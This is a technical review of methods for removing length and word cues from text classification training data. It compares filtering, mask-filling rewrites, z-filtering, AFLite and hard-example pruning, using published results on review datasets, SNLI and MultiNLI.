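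*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a study of detecting AI-written text, matched each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20 per cent. This removed about 1 per cent of one collection (from 46,726 texts to 46,210) and 5 per cent of the other (from 30,000 to 28,578). But a tolerance of 20 per cent can leave a length bias in place. If every machine answer were 15 per cent longer than its human partner, all the pairs would pass and length would still help predict the label. The paper does not report how well length alone predicts the label after matching, or how its detectors would have performed without matching.

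### When too little data is left

Matching examples by length can leave very few of them. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) investigated whether a small language model represents reasoning problems differently from factual questions, and needed examples of both with similar lengths. In a first comparison of one set of mathematics problems with one set of factual questions, length alone identified the type 96.5 per cent of the time. Pairing examples of nearly identical length left only 20 examples.

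Nabi then pooled four datasets, which gave 97,477 examples after deduplication, and matched them by length in bins 10 tokens wide, which left 400. Length alone still predicted the correct label 64.75 per cent of the time, so matching had reduced the bias but not removed it. Matching on length also leaves other cues in place. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 96 per cent on the same 400 examples, as mathematical vocabulary predicted the label almost as well as length had at the start.

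Heavy deletion doesn't always ruin a model. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) tested it on images, sorting them into groups by label and cue and cutting every group to the same size. This kept only 3.4 per cent of a collection of celebrity photographs. A large network trained on those photographs misclassified 15.1 per cent of the group it handled worst, compared with 25.6 per cent for a smaller network trained on the whole collection with the rare groups given more weight. Average error was about 11 per cent for both. But 3.4 per cent of that collection is still thousands of photographs, so the result is weak evidence about a dataset that shrinks to a few hundred texts.

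Weighting the examples avoids deleting any. In the two-bin example, each text from a bin's larger class would count two thirds as much as the others, which balances the classes while keeping all 2,000 texts. But a large network can eventually fit every training example whatever its weight, and the balance then loses its effect. In a toy problem in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), weighting worked as well as deletion only if training stopped at the right moment. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites theoretical work by Chaudhuri and colleagues (2023) in which deletion beats ordinary training when the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, as in the two-bin example.

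If a classifier works from a list of measured features, a developer can drop the length features. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, dropping them lowered accuracy only from 91.7 to 91.0 per cent. A model like RoBERTa infers length from the text itself, so there is no length feature to drop.

Another option is to shorten texts instead of deleting them. Ozaman (*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, 2026) did this for detectors of AI-written Kazakh. Only 0.5 per cent of the human passages had fewer than 120 words, compared with 18.5 per cent of the machine-written ones. The detectors often flagged short human texts as machine-written. Ozaman cut half of the human training passages to lengths drawn from the machine texts, and cut 15 per cent of both classes to excerpts of 40 to 120 words. The share of 50-word human excerpts wrongly flagged fell from 26.9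 to 13.2 per cent.

Changing the decision threshold helped more. A detector flags a text when its score passes a threshold, and Ozaman set separate thresholds for short texts using human writing of the same length. With these thresholds, length-matched training brought little further benefit. The detector wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent of the 50-word human excerpts with matched training and 1.5 per cent without it, but it caught only 67.3 per cent of the 50-word machine excerpts with matched training, compared with 79.4 per cent without it.

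Whether shortening works also depends on the task. Any part of a human-written passage is still human-written, so its label stays correct. But a product review may give its verdict in the last sentence, and cutting that sentence could make the label wrong.

### When length is a real signal

Matching treats all the information in length as unwanted, which is sometimes wrong. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that some users explicitly ask for length. Singhal and colleagues also accept that rewarding length may be legitimate when it reflects a more informative answer. Some of the accuracy their models lost through matching may therefore have come from legitimate use of length.

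In the insurance claims that led Baillargeon and Lamontagne to the problem, length is a useful signal only if its relation to the label holds when the classifier is used. A costly claim probably generates more paperwork, so length may help classify a completed file. But an early warning has to come while the file is still short, and a classifier that has learned to flag only long files would give it too late.

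Developers who match their data can still add the length information back later. In the two-bin example, matching deletes a third of class A's short texts and none of class B's, so a model trained on the matched data will estimate the odds that a short text belongs to class A at two thirds of their true value. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 corrects them, provided the model's probabilities are otherwise accurate. If the relation between length and label later changes, the developer can change or drop the multiplier without retraining the model.

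## Can masked-language-model rewrites do the same job?

Filtering needs texts from both classes at similar lengths. If every short text belongs to one class and every long text to the other, filtering deletes the whole dataset. Baillargeon and Lamontagne tried to create texts of the missing lengths by using RoBERTa to lengthen texts from the short class and shorten texts from the long one. This weakened the length shortcut, but filtering worked much better wherever it was also possible.

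### How a review gets longer or shorter

In the biased review data, positive reviews are short and negative ones are long. In the first version of their study, *Reducing Sequence Length Learning Impacts on Transformer Models* (2022), Baillargeon and Lamontagne lengthen a positive review in three steps.

1. They draw the number of tokens to add. For a review of *m* tokens, this number follows a binomial distribution with a rate of 0.15, like the number of heads in *m* tosses of a coin that lands heads 15 per cent of the time. The rate copies RoBERTa's pretraining.

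2. They insert that many masks into the review.

3. RoBERTa fills each mask with a token that fits the words on both sides.

To shorten a negative review, they replace two words with a single mask, repeat this at a random number of places, and have RoBERTa fill the masks. Each replacement makes the review one word shorter. Deleting words outright would more often leave an ungrammatical sentence. Two invented reviews show both operations:

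| Stage | Positive review, lengthened | Negative review, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The mop arrived quickly and works well on tiled floors. | The mop broke after two weeks and the handle came loose. |
| With masks | The ___ mop arrived quickly and works ___ well on tiled floors. | The mop broke after ___ and the handle came loose. |
| Filled | The new mop arrived quickly and works very well on tiled floors. | The mop broke after cleaning and the handle came loose. |

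Each rewrite keeps the original's label and joins the originals in the training data.

The method assumes that the new words leave the label correct. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021) note in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* that randomly added words can change a text's sentiment, since one extra "not" may reverse a sentence's meaning. Baillargeon and Lamontagne print six rewritten Amazon reviews and judge that all keep their general sentiment. In one of the shortened reviews, though, "Have been a big user" appears to have become "Not a big user". The label is still correct only because the review complains about a newer version of the product.

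### Why most rewrites stay on the same side of the cut

In the Amazon data with zero overlap, positive reviews have fewer than 80 tokens and negative ones have more. Lengthening adds about 15 per cent to a review, so a review usually has to start with about 70 tokens to reach 80. A 60-token review would need 20 insertions but receives nine on average, and 20 or more only about three times in 10,000. If shortening works at a similar rate, only negative reviews of up to about 94 tokens drop below 80.

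Most rewrites follow the same length rule as the originals. The overlap rises from zero to only 24 per cent on Amazon and 15 per cent on Yelp.

The rewrites also don't reach the lengths where they would help the classifier most. A positive review of just under 80 tokens grows to about 92, roughly the length of the shortest positive reviews in the reverse test. Training examples of around 200 tokens are all still negative, so at that length nothing in the data contradicts the rule that long reviews are negative.

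Repeating the procedure would lengthen texts further, but the model would write a larger share of each one. Lengthening a review from 40 to 80 tokens takes about five rounds at 15 per cent, after which RoBERTa has written half of the text. Making the real articles in Haroon's Urdu corpus as long as the fake ones would take about nine rounds and leave each article about 70 per cent machine-written.

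### Rewriting compared with filtering

Baillargeon and Lamontagne tested rewriting on the same eight biased training sets as filtering. All the accuracies below are for the original test sets.

| Training data | Overlap, before → after rewriting (%) | Untreated (%) | Rewriting (%) | Filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80 → 84 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 95.4 |
| Amazon | 50 → 65 | 70.3 | 77.2 | 95.2 |
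| Amazon | 25 → 46 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 94.7 |
| Amazon | 0 → 24 | 53.2 | 62.8 | no data left |
| Yelp | 80 → 89 | 94.4 | 86.6 | 98.1 |
| Yelp | 50 → 62 | 74.6 | 73.9 | 97.8 |
| Yelp | 25 → 40 | 64.5 | 79.1 | 97.5 |
| Yelp | 0 → 15 | 56.0 | 69.0 | no data left |

Rewriting raised accuracy in six of the eight cases and lowered it in the other two, both on Yelp. Filtering did better in all six cases where both methods were possible, by between 5 and 25 points. This artificial bias is unusually easy to filter out, which favours filtering somewhat, but rewriting the same data still left most of the damage from the bias in place.

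Rewriting is therefore worth considering mainly when the classes do not overlap at all, and even then it recovers only part of the accuracy lost to the bias. Removing the overlap lowered the Amazon model's accuracy by 41.5 points, and rewriting restored 9.6 of them. On Yelp, accuracy fell by 41.6 points and rewriting restored 13.

More training text alone probably doesn't explain the gains. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) tested 11 ways of generating extra training examples, none of them plain mask-filling, with five runs for most results. On a nearly balanced set of film-review sentences, macro F1 was 0.874 without extra examples and between 0.868 and 0.879 with them. If extra text adds so little on a sentiment task, the nine-point improvement on Amazon most likely came from weakening the length rule.

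The Yelp results are harder to explain. After rewriting, the model that started from 25 per cent overlap scored five points higher than the one that started from 50 per cent, although its training data was still more biased. Each score comes from a single run, so variation between runs may explain some of this gap. It could also explain the small drop from 74.6 to 73.9 per cent. But the drop of almost eight points at 80 per cent overlap suggests that rewriting can lower scores substantially when the original bias is mild.

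### How much of the shortcut remains

Overall accuracy doesn't show exactly how much a treated model still relies on length, but it narrows the possibilities. The Amazon model treated at zero overlap scored 62.8 per cent overall, and the gap test made up about 53 per cent of the test reviews. If the model got the whole gap test right, it got about 21 per cent of the reverse test right. For it to reach 50 per cent on the reverse test, the level of guessing, its gap score would have had to fall to about 74 per cent.

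The first version of the study settles which of these happened, because it gives the difference between the gap and reverse scores after rewriting. Let *A* be the overall accuracy, *D* that difference and *w* the share of test reviews in the gap test. Then

reverse score = *A* − *wD*, and gap score = reverse score + *D*.

For Amazon at zero overlap, *D* is 77.8 points, so the reverse score is about 21 per cent and the gap score about 99. Applied to the untreated models, the formula reproduces their published scores closely, except for Amazon at zero overlap. There the first version gives a reverse score of 7 per cent and the revised version gives zero, which is the only one of the two that fits the overall accuracy. The scores after rewriting in this table are estimates from the formula:

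| Training data | Overlap before (%) | Gap test, before → after (%) | Reverse test, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80 | 97 → 93 | 77 → 88 |
| Amazon | 50 | 98 → 96 | 38 → 56 |
| Amazon | 25 | 99 → 98 | 15 → 37 |
| Amazon | 0 | 100 → 99 | 0 → 21 |
| Yelp | 80 | 99 → 84 | 89 → 90 |
| Yelp | 50 | 99 → 94 | 43 → 49 |
| Yelp | 25 | 100 → 97 | 19 → 57 |
| Yelp | 0 | 100 → 98 | 0 → 32 |

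Reverse scores rose in every case, so rewriting weakened the shortcut. But four of the eight models still did worse than guessing on reviews that break the length rule, which means length still often overrode the content. The first version also reports gap scores for the filtered models. Combined with their overall accuracy, these imply reverse scores of about 94 per cent on Amazon and 97 per cent on Yelp, even at 25 per cent overlap.

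Baillargeon and Lamontagne count rewriting as a success if overall accuracy improves and the gap score stays close to that of a model trained on unaltered data. The second condition guards against treatments that improve classification of unusual reviews but worsen it for ordinary ones, as happened on Yelp at 80 per cent overlap. But meeting it is weak evidence that the shortcut is gone, because a model that uses only length gets a perfect gap score. The model trained on unaltered Amazon data scored 95 per cent on the gap test, so a score of 99 after treatment is a sign that length is still helping.

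### The edits could become a new cue

Baillargeon and Lamontagne lengthen only positive reviews and shorten only negative ones, so a classifier could learn to predict the label from traces of insertion or compression instead of from length. This is an inference from the design, and they did not test for it, but their description of the rewrites makes it plausible. They suggest that RoBERTa corrected some of the grammar and punctuation in the lengthened reviews, and they find the shortened ones worse than the originals. The quality of the writing would then help predict the label, since the positive reviews would be more fluent.

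Rewriting first and then filtering, to keep only the lengths that both classes now share, has the same problem. Filtering would remove the many originals whose length still reveals the label. But in the Amazon data with zero overlap, every remaining positive review above 80 tokens would have been lengthened, and every remaining negative review below 80 would have been shortened. At any given length, signs of editing would become a strong clue to the label.

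A developer could check for this by lengthening some held-out negative reviews with RoBERTa and counting how many the classifier now labels positive. Since greater length pushes the prediction towards negative, a shift towards positive would suggest that the inserted words caused it. The developer could prevent the problem by applying both operations to both classes and keeping similar numbers of each kind of rewrite. A smaller share of rewrites would then contradict the length rule, so the developer would need more rewrites to get the same overlap.

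### What mask-filling does to classifiers in general

Researchers first used this kind of rewriting to expand small datasets. *Contextual Augmentation* (2018) replaced words with the predictions of a bidirectional language model, which also received the text's label so that the new words would fit the class. This helped classifiers more than swapping in synonyms did, though the improvement was sometimes marginal. *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (Wu, Lv and colleagues, 2018) adapted BERT in the same way and reported gains on six classification tasks.

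Passing the label to the model matters for sentiment because positive and negative words often fit the same sentence. Ordinary BERT or RoBERTa may fill "the film was ___" with "terrible" even when the review is positive. Baillargeon and Lamontagne used RoBERTa's standard masked language model, so only the surrounding words could keep replacements consistent with the label. Giving the model the label would reduce this risk, but the model might then favour words already associated with that label, which would strengthen other cues.

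By 2024, researchers treated mask-filling as a standard technique. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024) compares large language models with established methods, including inserting masks at random between words. The same operation is used here to lengthen a review.

The early gains came from convolutional and recurrent networks, which learned their task largely from the labelled data, but pretrained classifiers have less to gain. Bayer and colleagues report that Longpre and colleagues found many augmentation methods did not help large pretrained models, possibly because pretraining had already made them insensitive to such small changes. Longpre and colleagues suggest that new examples help only if they contain patterns the model has not seen. A model trained on the biased data would not have seen long positive reviews, so rewriting is more likely to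 help with the length shortcut than as a general way to add data.

*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested Wu and colleagues' method on four newer classifiers, using two sentiment datasets and two NLI datasets. On sentiment, accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons, by up to 3.8 points, and rose in one. On NLI, it rose in five of eight, by up to 5.8 points. These ordinary test scores suggest that the method can reduce accuracy on sentiment, but they do not measure whether it removes a shortcut.

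*Iterative Mask Filling* (Kesgin and Amasyali, 2024) found a similar split between tasks with a more aggressive method, which masks every word of a text in turn and draws a replacement from BERT's five most likely suggestions. For example, it changed "We introduce a new language representation model called BERT" to "they developed a natural language processing system called BERT". Kesgin and Amasyali trained a small network on the original texts plus one or four rewrites of each.

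| Dataset | Task | No rewrites (%) | One rewrite each (%) | Four rewrites each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | topic | 69.5 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| News categories | topic | 59.0 | 60.7 | 61.3 |
| Financial text | sentiment | 67.2 | 66.6 | 64.5 |
| Tweets | sentiment | 62.3 | 61.8 | 60.8 |

The gains on topic classification are smaller than the variation between runs, but the losses on sentiment classification with four rewrites exceed it. Kesgin and Amasyali suspect that some rewrites no longer matched their labels. This would affect sentiment more, because many words in an article indicate its topic, while the sentiment of a short text may depend on one word. Baillargeon and Lamontagne change far fewer words, so their rewrites should be less likely to have the wrong label, but their task is also sentiment classification.

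Kesgin and Amasyali improved their results by discarding doubtful rewrites. They trained a classifier on the original texts, calculated its loss on each rewrite and kept those with the lowest losses. Keeping 80 per cent worked well on most datasets. However, this check could preserve a length shortcut. A classifier trained on the biased reviews would label a positive review lengthened to 90 tokens as negative, so its loss would be high and the check would discard the rewrite. Most of the remaining rewrites would follow the length rule. A developer who wants to screen rewrites for wrong labels therefore needs human reviewers or a classifier that was not trained on the biased data.

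### Options when the classes do not overlap

Recent studies of length bias have tried other remedies. Haroon only truncated the Urdu articles, and *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* uses examples in a prompt to counteract a bias that a fine-tuned model has learned. Grunenwald and colleagues, who cite the experiments on reviews, changed the training objective rather than the texts. The evidence for mask-filling as a remedy for length bias therefore still comes mainly from the eight single runs from 2022.

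Grunenwald and colleagues used invariant risk minimisation, which needs training data in at least two parts, with the cue more reliable in one than in the other, as length was in their film descriptions. Training adds a penalty whenever multiplying all the classifier's scores by a constant would lower the loss within one part. A classifier that relies on length incurs this penalty, because the right confidence for a cue that is correct 70 per cent of the time is too low for one that is correct 90 per cent of the time.

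They tried this on three datasets with three kinds of bias, including length. Accuracy on test data with the cue reversed rose by 6.9 to 58.1 points in all nine cases, while in-distribution accuracy fell by 2.2 to 11.7 points. But the method cannot replace rewriting at zero overlap. If length predicts the label perfectly in every part of the data, its reliability never varies, so the penalty cannot distinguish length from content.

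Baillargeon and Lamontagne give another argument for rewriting, which is that it keeps all the original examples. They suspect that pretraining helps less on a task with specialised vocabulary, which would then need more examples than a filter leaves. However, a model pretrained on general text may also be bad at filling gaps in medical notes or claim files, and Baillargeon and Lamontagne tested rewriting only on consumer reviews.

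Collecting a modest number of real texts may be the better option. The first version of the study estimates that about 1,000 reviews of similar length were enough for acceptable accuracy on both Amazon and Yelp, though it does not define "acceptable", and a specialised task may need more. Insurers may already have some of the missing texts. Long files on costly claims start out short, so an insurer that keeps dated records could train on the versions from their first weeks. These would be real documents with known outcomes, at the length an early-warning system would have to classify.

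## Can filtering remove many cues, or cues nobody has named?

Length is a single number, so a developer who suspects that it predicts the label can measure it and match the classes on it. Words are harder because SNLI contains about 28,000 different ones, and any of them might predict a label. A dataset may also contain cues that nobody has thought to check. When researchers can list the possible cues, they score each one and delete examples that contain the most biased cues. To find cues they haven't listed, they use a model to identify examples that are suspiciously easy to classify.

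### Scoring the cues on a list

Gardner and colleagues score cues with the z-statistic. Suppose a feature occurs in *n* examples, and a share *p̂* of them have a particular label. If the feature revealed nothing about the label, that share would be close to *p*₀, which is one third when three labels are equally common. The z-statistic is

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

The numerator is the departure from an even split. The denominator is the departure that chance typically produces in *n* examples, which shrinks as *n* grows.

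In SNLI, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other pairs, so *n* is 2,381 and *p̂* is 0.9945. Chance typically moves the share by √(0.2222/2,381), or about 0.0097. The share differs from 1/3 by 0.661, which is about 68 times as large, so *z* is about 68.

Testing 28,000 words produces false positives, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold of about *z* = 5. A word that occurs 100 times exceeds this threshold if 57 per cent of its examples share a label, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36 per cent. The test therefore also flags common words that are only slightly associated with one class. The words "for" and "to" have the highest scores for the neutral class.

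Models appear to learn these slight leanings too. Gardner and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained model on single-word inputs, leaving the other sentence empty. For each class, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the class a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

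As with length, balancing by deletion costs most when the cue is strong. With three labels, it keeps all the exceptions and half as many examples that follow the cue. If the cue is right in a share *p* of its examples, the share that survives is

1.5(1 − *p*).

For "nobody", this is 0.8 per cent, or about 20 of 2,381 examples. Gardner and colleagues point out that filtering such an extreme cue could effectively remove the word from the data. A model could then learn very little about how "nobody" affects meaning.

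Some datasets have weaker cues than others. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) reports that the most informative word pair in SNLI, "nobody is", predicts contradiction at odds of 222 to 1. In MultiNLI, the most informative pair is "and never", at 8 to 1. At those odds, balancing would keep about a sixth of the examples.

### Filtering many listed cues at once

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, use the z-statistic to filter examples by a list of features. For NLI, the list includes every word and two-word phrase, counted separately in the premise and the hypothesis. It also includes the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, the share of its words that appear in the premise, and the label that a BERT classifier predicts from the hypothesis alone.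 Developers can add any other feature that should not predict the label.

The method, called z-filtering, builds a new dataset in batches:

1. Start with an empty set of accepted examples.

2. Calculate the z-statistic of every feature for every label in the accepted set, and list the 20 most biased features for each label.

3. Take the next batch from the original dataset. Reject each example that contains a feature on its own label's list, and accept the others.

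4. Return to step 2 until no examples are left.

Once "nobody" is on the list for contradiction, the filter rejects further contradictions with the word but can still accept neutral and entailed pairs with it. As it accepts more of these, the word's z-statistic falls. When other features become more biased than "nobody", the word drops off the list and the filter can accept contradictions with it again.

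The most biased feature in SNLI is the label a classifier predicts from the hypothesis alone, with z-statistics between 422 and 436. The z-statistic is 123 for high word overlap, 93 for "sleeping" and 68 for "nobody". If the classifier predicts each label about equally often, z-statistics above 420 imply that it gets roughly 80 per cent of the training labels right. Balancing this one feature would leave about 29 per cent of the data. The full filter kept 23 per cent, so the hypothesis-only prediction could account for most of the data removed.

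Wu and colleagues trained BERT five times each on the original and filtered data. SNLI-hard is the part of the test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training data | Examples | SNLI test (%) | SNLI-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,000 | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| After z-filtering | 127,000 | 84.9 | 80.5 |

Filtering lowered accuracy on the full test set but barely changed it on SNLI-hard, the examples where the cues fail. SNLI-hard makes up about a third of the test set, so accuracy on the rest, where the cues help, must have fallen from about 95 to 87 per cent. The filtered model probably relied less on the cues, but it did not get better at the hard examples.

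Some of the accuracy loss comes from having less data. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that training BERT on a random 92,000 SNLI examples instead of all 550,000 lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points. Wu and colleagues did not train on a random 127,000 examples for comparison, so their results don't separate the benefit of removing cues from the harm of losing data. Accuracy on SNLI-hard clearly improved only when they also added generated examples.

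The final dataset, which includes generated examples, still has detectable biases. The highest z-statistics are about 17, well above the threshold of 5. Hypotheses of fewer than five tokens are still labelled entailment disproportionately often, with a *z* of 17.4. But the imbalance is small. In a group of 10,000 examples, a *z* of 17 means that 41 per cent have the same label, compared with 33 per cent in balanced data.

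### AFLite, for cues nobody has listed

The hypothesis-only classifier already finds some cues that nobody has named, since it can use any pattern in the hypothesis. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, applies the same idea to the whole input. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced it while building a test of common-sense reasoning, and Le Bras and colleagues then applied it to existing datasets. For SNLI, it works as follows:

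1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training data and put that tenth aside. Use the model to convert every other example into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it.

2. Choose 50,000 examples at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. This is a simple model that scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers. Use it to predict the labels of the remaining examples. Do this 64 times with different random choices.

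3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions by classifiers that did not train on it.

4. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but only those with scores of at least 75 per cent.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on what remains, stopping at a target size or when fewer than 10,000 examples qualify for deletion.

The aim is to find a subset of the data in which the embeddings predict held-out labels as badly as possible. Comparing all subsets would take far too long, but the average held-out accuracy is the average of the examples' individual scores, so deleting the most predictable examples is a reasonable approximation.

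Repeating the filtering matters because each deletion changes which patterns predict the labels. Le Bras and colleagues compared the full procedure with a single pass that used one model and left the same number of examples. RoBERTa scored 72.1 per cent on the data from the single pass and 62.6 per cent on the data from the full procedure.

The first test of AFLite used artificial data with a known cue. The points lay in concentric rings, and each point's label depended on its ring, so no linear classifier could separate the classes by position. Added features revealed the label for three quarters of the points. In the version with the most clearly separated rings, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5 to 50.7 per cent, about chance. The accuracy of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0 to 90.7 per cent, so the filter had removed the cue and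 left the task mostly intact.

This design suits AFLite unusually well because a linear classifier could use only the cue. In real text, a linear classifier working from RoBERTa's embeddings can often also use the meaning, so an example may be predictable either because it contains a cue or because it is easy.

Sakaguchi and colleagues' data contains the kind of cue that AFLite can find and a word list would miss. Each problem is a sentence with a blank and two possible answers. In one deleted pair, a monkey loves some balls and ignores some blocks because it finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. "Exciting" matches the balls it loves and "dull" matches the blocks it ignores, so matching sentiment gives the answer. Neither word points to a fixed answer by itself.

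AFLite kept 12,282 of about 47,000 problems. On a measure of how far apart the two classes' embeddings lie, the full data scored 2.53 and a random subset 2.51. A filter based on individual words reduced the score only to 2.42, while AFLite reduced it to 0.12. AFLite's score is lower partly because it used the same embeddings to choose which problems to delete.

### What AFLite did for SNLI models

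A better check is to train a model on the filtered data and test it on examples without SNLI's cues. One such test, HANS, published in 2019, targets models that answer "entailment" whenever two sentences share their words. Every pair in HANS has this overlap, but the premise does not always entail the hypothesis (*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, 2021).

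HANS covers three patterns. In the lexical overlap pattern, all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, in any order. In the subsequence pattern, they form an unbroken string in the premise. In the constituent pattern, that string is also a complete grammatical unit. The table gives an invented example of each, in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

| Pattern | Premise | Hypothesis |
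|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The judge was thanked by the lawyer. | The judge thanked the lawyer. |
| Subsequence | The lawyer near the judge slept. | The judge slept. |
| Constituent | If the judge slept, the lawyer left. | The judge slept. |

Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all 550,000 SNLI examples, on 182,000 that AFLite kept, and on a random 182,000. These are its average accuracies over five runs on the HANS pairs that are not entailed:

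| Pattern | All data (%) | Random subset (%) | AFLite subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| Subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| Constituent | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

The random subset's results show that losing two thirds of the data does considerable harm. Even with this loss, AFLite scored higher than the full dataset on all three patterns, so which examples remain matters a great deal. The subsequence result is the most reliable, while AFLite's constituent score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

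However, a change in the mix of labels may explain part of the gain. Le Bras and colleagues note that AFLite left many more neutral examples than contradictions. HANS counts "neutral" as correct for any pair that is not entailed, so a model that had simply become more likely to answer "neutral" would score higher on these pairs. Le Bras and colleagues do not report accuracy on the entailed pairs, which would show whether this happened. To guard against the same problem in Z-filtering, Wu and colleagues add a dummy feature to every example, so the method treats any label that becomes too common as a bias.

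Results on other tests were mixed. Accuracy on questions about who did what to whom fell from 72.6 per cent with all the data to 69.9 per cent with the AFLite subset. It also fell from 73.5 to 72.0 per cent on pairs with distracting text and from 79.8 to 79.5 per cent on pairs with typing errors, but both drops are within the variation between runs. On pairs that require world knowledge, accuracy rose from 51.8 to 53.9 per cent, but it reached 56.4 per cent with the random subset, so the gain is not evidence for the filter.

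Le Bras and colleagues also continued training the full-data and AFLite models on each of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. The AFLite model scored 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points higher, respectively. These are single runs with no random subset for comparison, so only the first difference is large enough to be of much interest.

### A HANS score that is easy to misread

Wu and colleagues' comparison of methods lists AFLite's HANS score as 59.6 per cent. An ordinary RoBERTa model trained on SNLI scores 65.3 per cent, although it is smaller than the model used with AFLite, which makes AFLite look worse than no filtering.

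The two numbers measure different things. AFLite's 59.6 is the average of its three scores on non-entailed pairs: 94.1, 46.3 and 38.5. A full HANS score also includes the entailed pairs, which make up half the test. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50 per cent on the full test but zero on the non-entailed pairs.

AFLite's score should instead be compared with the same average for the other two training sets, which is 46.1 per cent for the full dataset and 30.0 per cent for the random subset. On this measure, AFLite gained 13.5 points over the full dataset, although the change in the mix of labels may still account for part of the gain.

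### What the fall from 92 to 62 per cent means

Le Bras and colleagues also used AFLite to make benchmarks harder. To do this, they filtered the training data more strictly, leaving 92,000 SNLI examples, and filtered the evaluation data too.

| Predictor | Original SNLI (%) | Filtered SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| Human annotators | 88.1 | 77.8 |

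The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point drop, because a model trained on 92,000 random examples scored 88.3 per cent. MultiNLI also became much harder, and RoBERTa's score fell from 90.3 to 66.2 per cent.

But those 30 points don't measure how much accuracy had come from cues. AFLite deletes the examples that a classifier using RoBERTa's embeddings finds easy, so RoBERTa's score has to fall whatever made them easy. One deleted example pairs a premise about a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand with the hypothesis "A man smiles." The word overlap is a cue, but the inference is also simple and correct. Human accuracy also fell, by about 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may remove examples that are genuinely easy.

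But the examples that remain after filtering are also hard for models other than the one that supplied the embeddings. RoBERTa's accuracy still fell by 13.7 points when AFLite used embeddings from a much older type of network, and BERT's fell by 34.3 points when AFLite used RoBERTa's embeddings. Evidently, many of the same examples are easy for the different models.

AFLite's advantage over a full dataset may also depend on pretraining. An image classifier trained on all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, scored 20.6 per cent on a set of unusual photographs. When trained on 40 per cent of ImageNet, it scored 10.4 per cent if AFLite selected the pictures and 8.5 per cent if they were selected at random. Filtering beat random deletion, as it had with text, but did not make up for the lost data. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that language models need fewer examples because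 they start with strong representations from pretraining.

### Deleting the hard examples instead

AFLite is based on the assumption that an unwanted cue makes examples easy. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, argue that this holds only for strong cues. They find that a weak cue barely changes how difficult an example is, and that a model learns the cue mainly from examples whose real content is hard.

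They demonstrated this with text from MultiNLI. They removed every training pair that contained a negation word, which left 191,504 examples, 57,498 of them contradictions. They then added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions, either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest. To measure the effect, they added "never" to neutral and entailed test pairs and recorded the lower of the two classes' accuracies.

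| Training data | Accuracy on the worse class (%) |
|---|---|
| No added "never" | 67.4 |
| "Never" added to the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2 |
| "Never" added to the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0 |

A cue in 0.05 per cent of the training data was enough to make the model fail almost completely. This is probably because the model already has a low loss on an easy contradiction from its content, so it gains little from using "never". When the content is hard, the added word is a much simpler way to predict the label. Some of the hardest examples may also be mislabelled, in which case their content suggests a different label from the one given. This would fit Grunenwald and colleagues' finding that their classifier relied more on length when a fifth of the training labels were wrong.

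The remedy is to delete a small, equal share of the hardest examples in every class. This requires neither a list of cues nor knowledge of which examples contain them. Mulchandani and Kim measure difficulty by how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label early in training.

However, Mulchandani and Kim tested this remedy for unknown cues only on images. In one test, some of the men in the training photographs wore glasses, but none of the women did. Deleting a small share of the hardest photographs greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. They also tried deleting only men with glasses. Removing a few of the hardest of these photographs helped, but removing up to 97 per cent of the easiest made no difference.

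Mulchandani and Kim tested pruning on text using the original MultiNLI, where negation words are a strong cue for contradiction. Nearly half the examples with negation words fall in the easiest quarter of the data and only 15 per cent in the hardest quarter, so deleting the hardest examples overall would mostly remove ones without the cue. Instead, they deleted the hardest examples within the groups that have the cue, which requires knowing the cue in advance.

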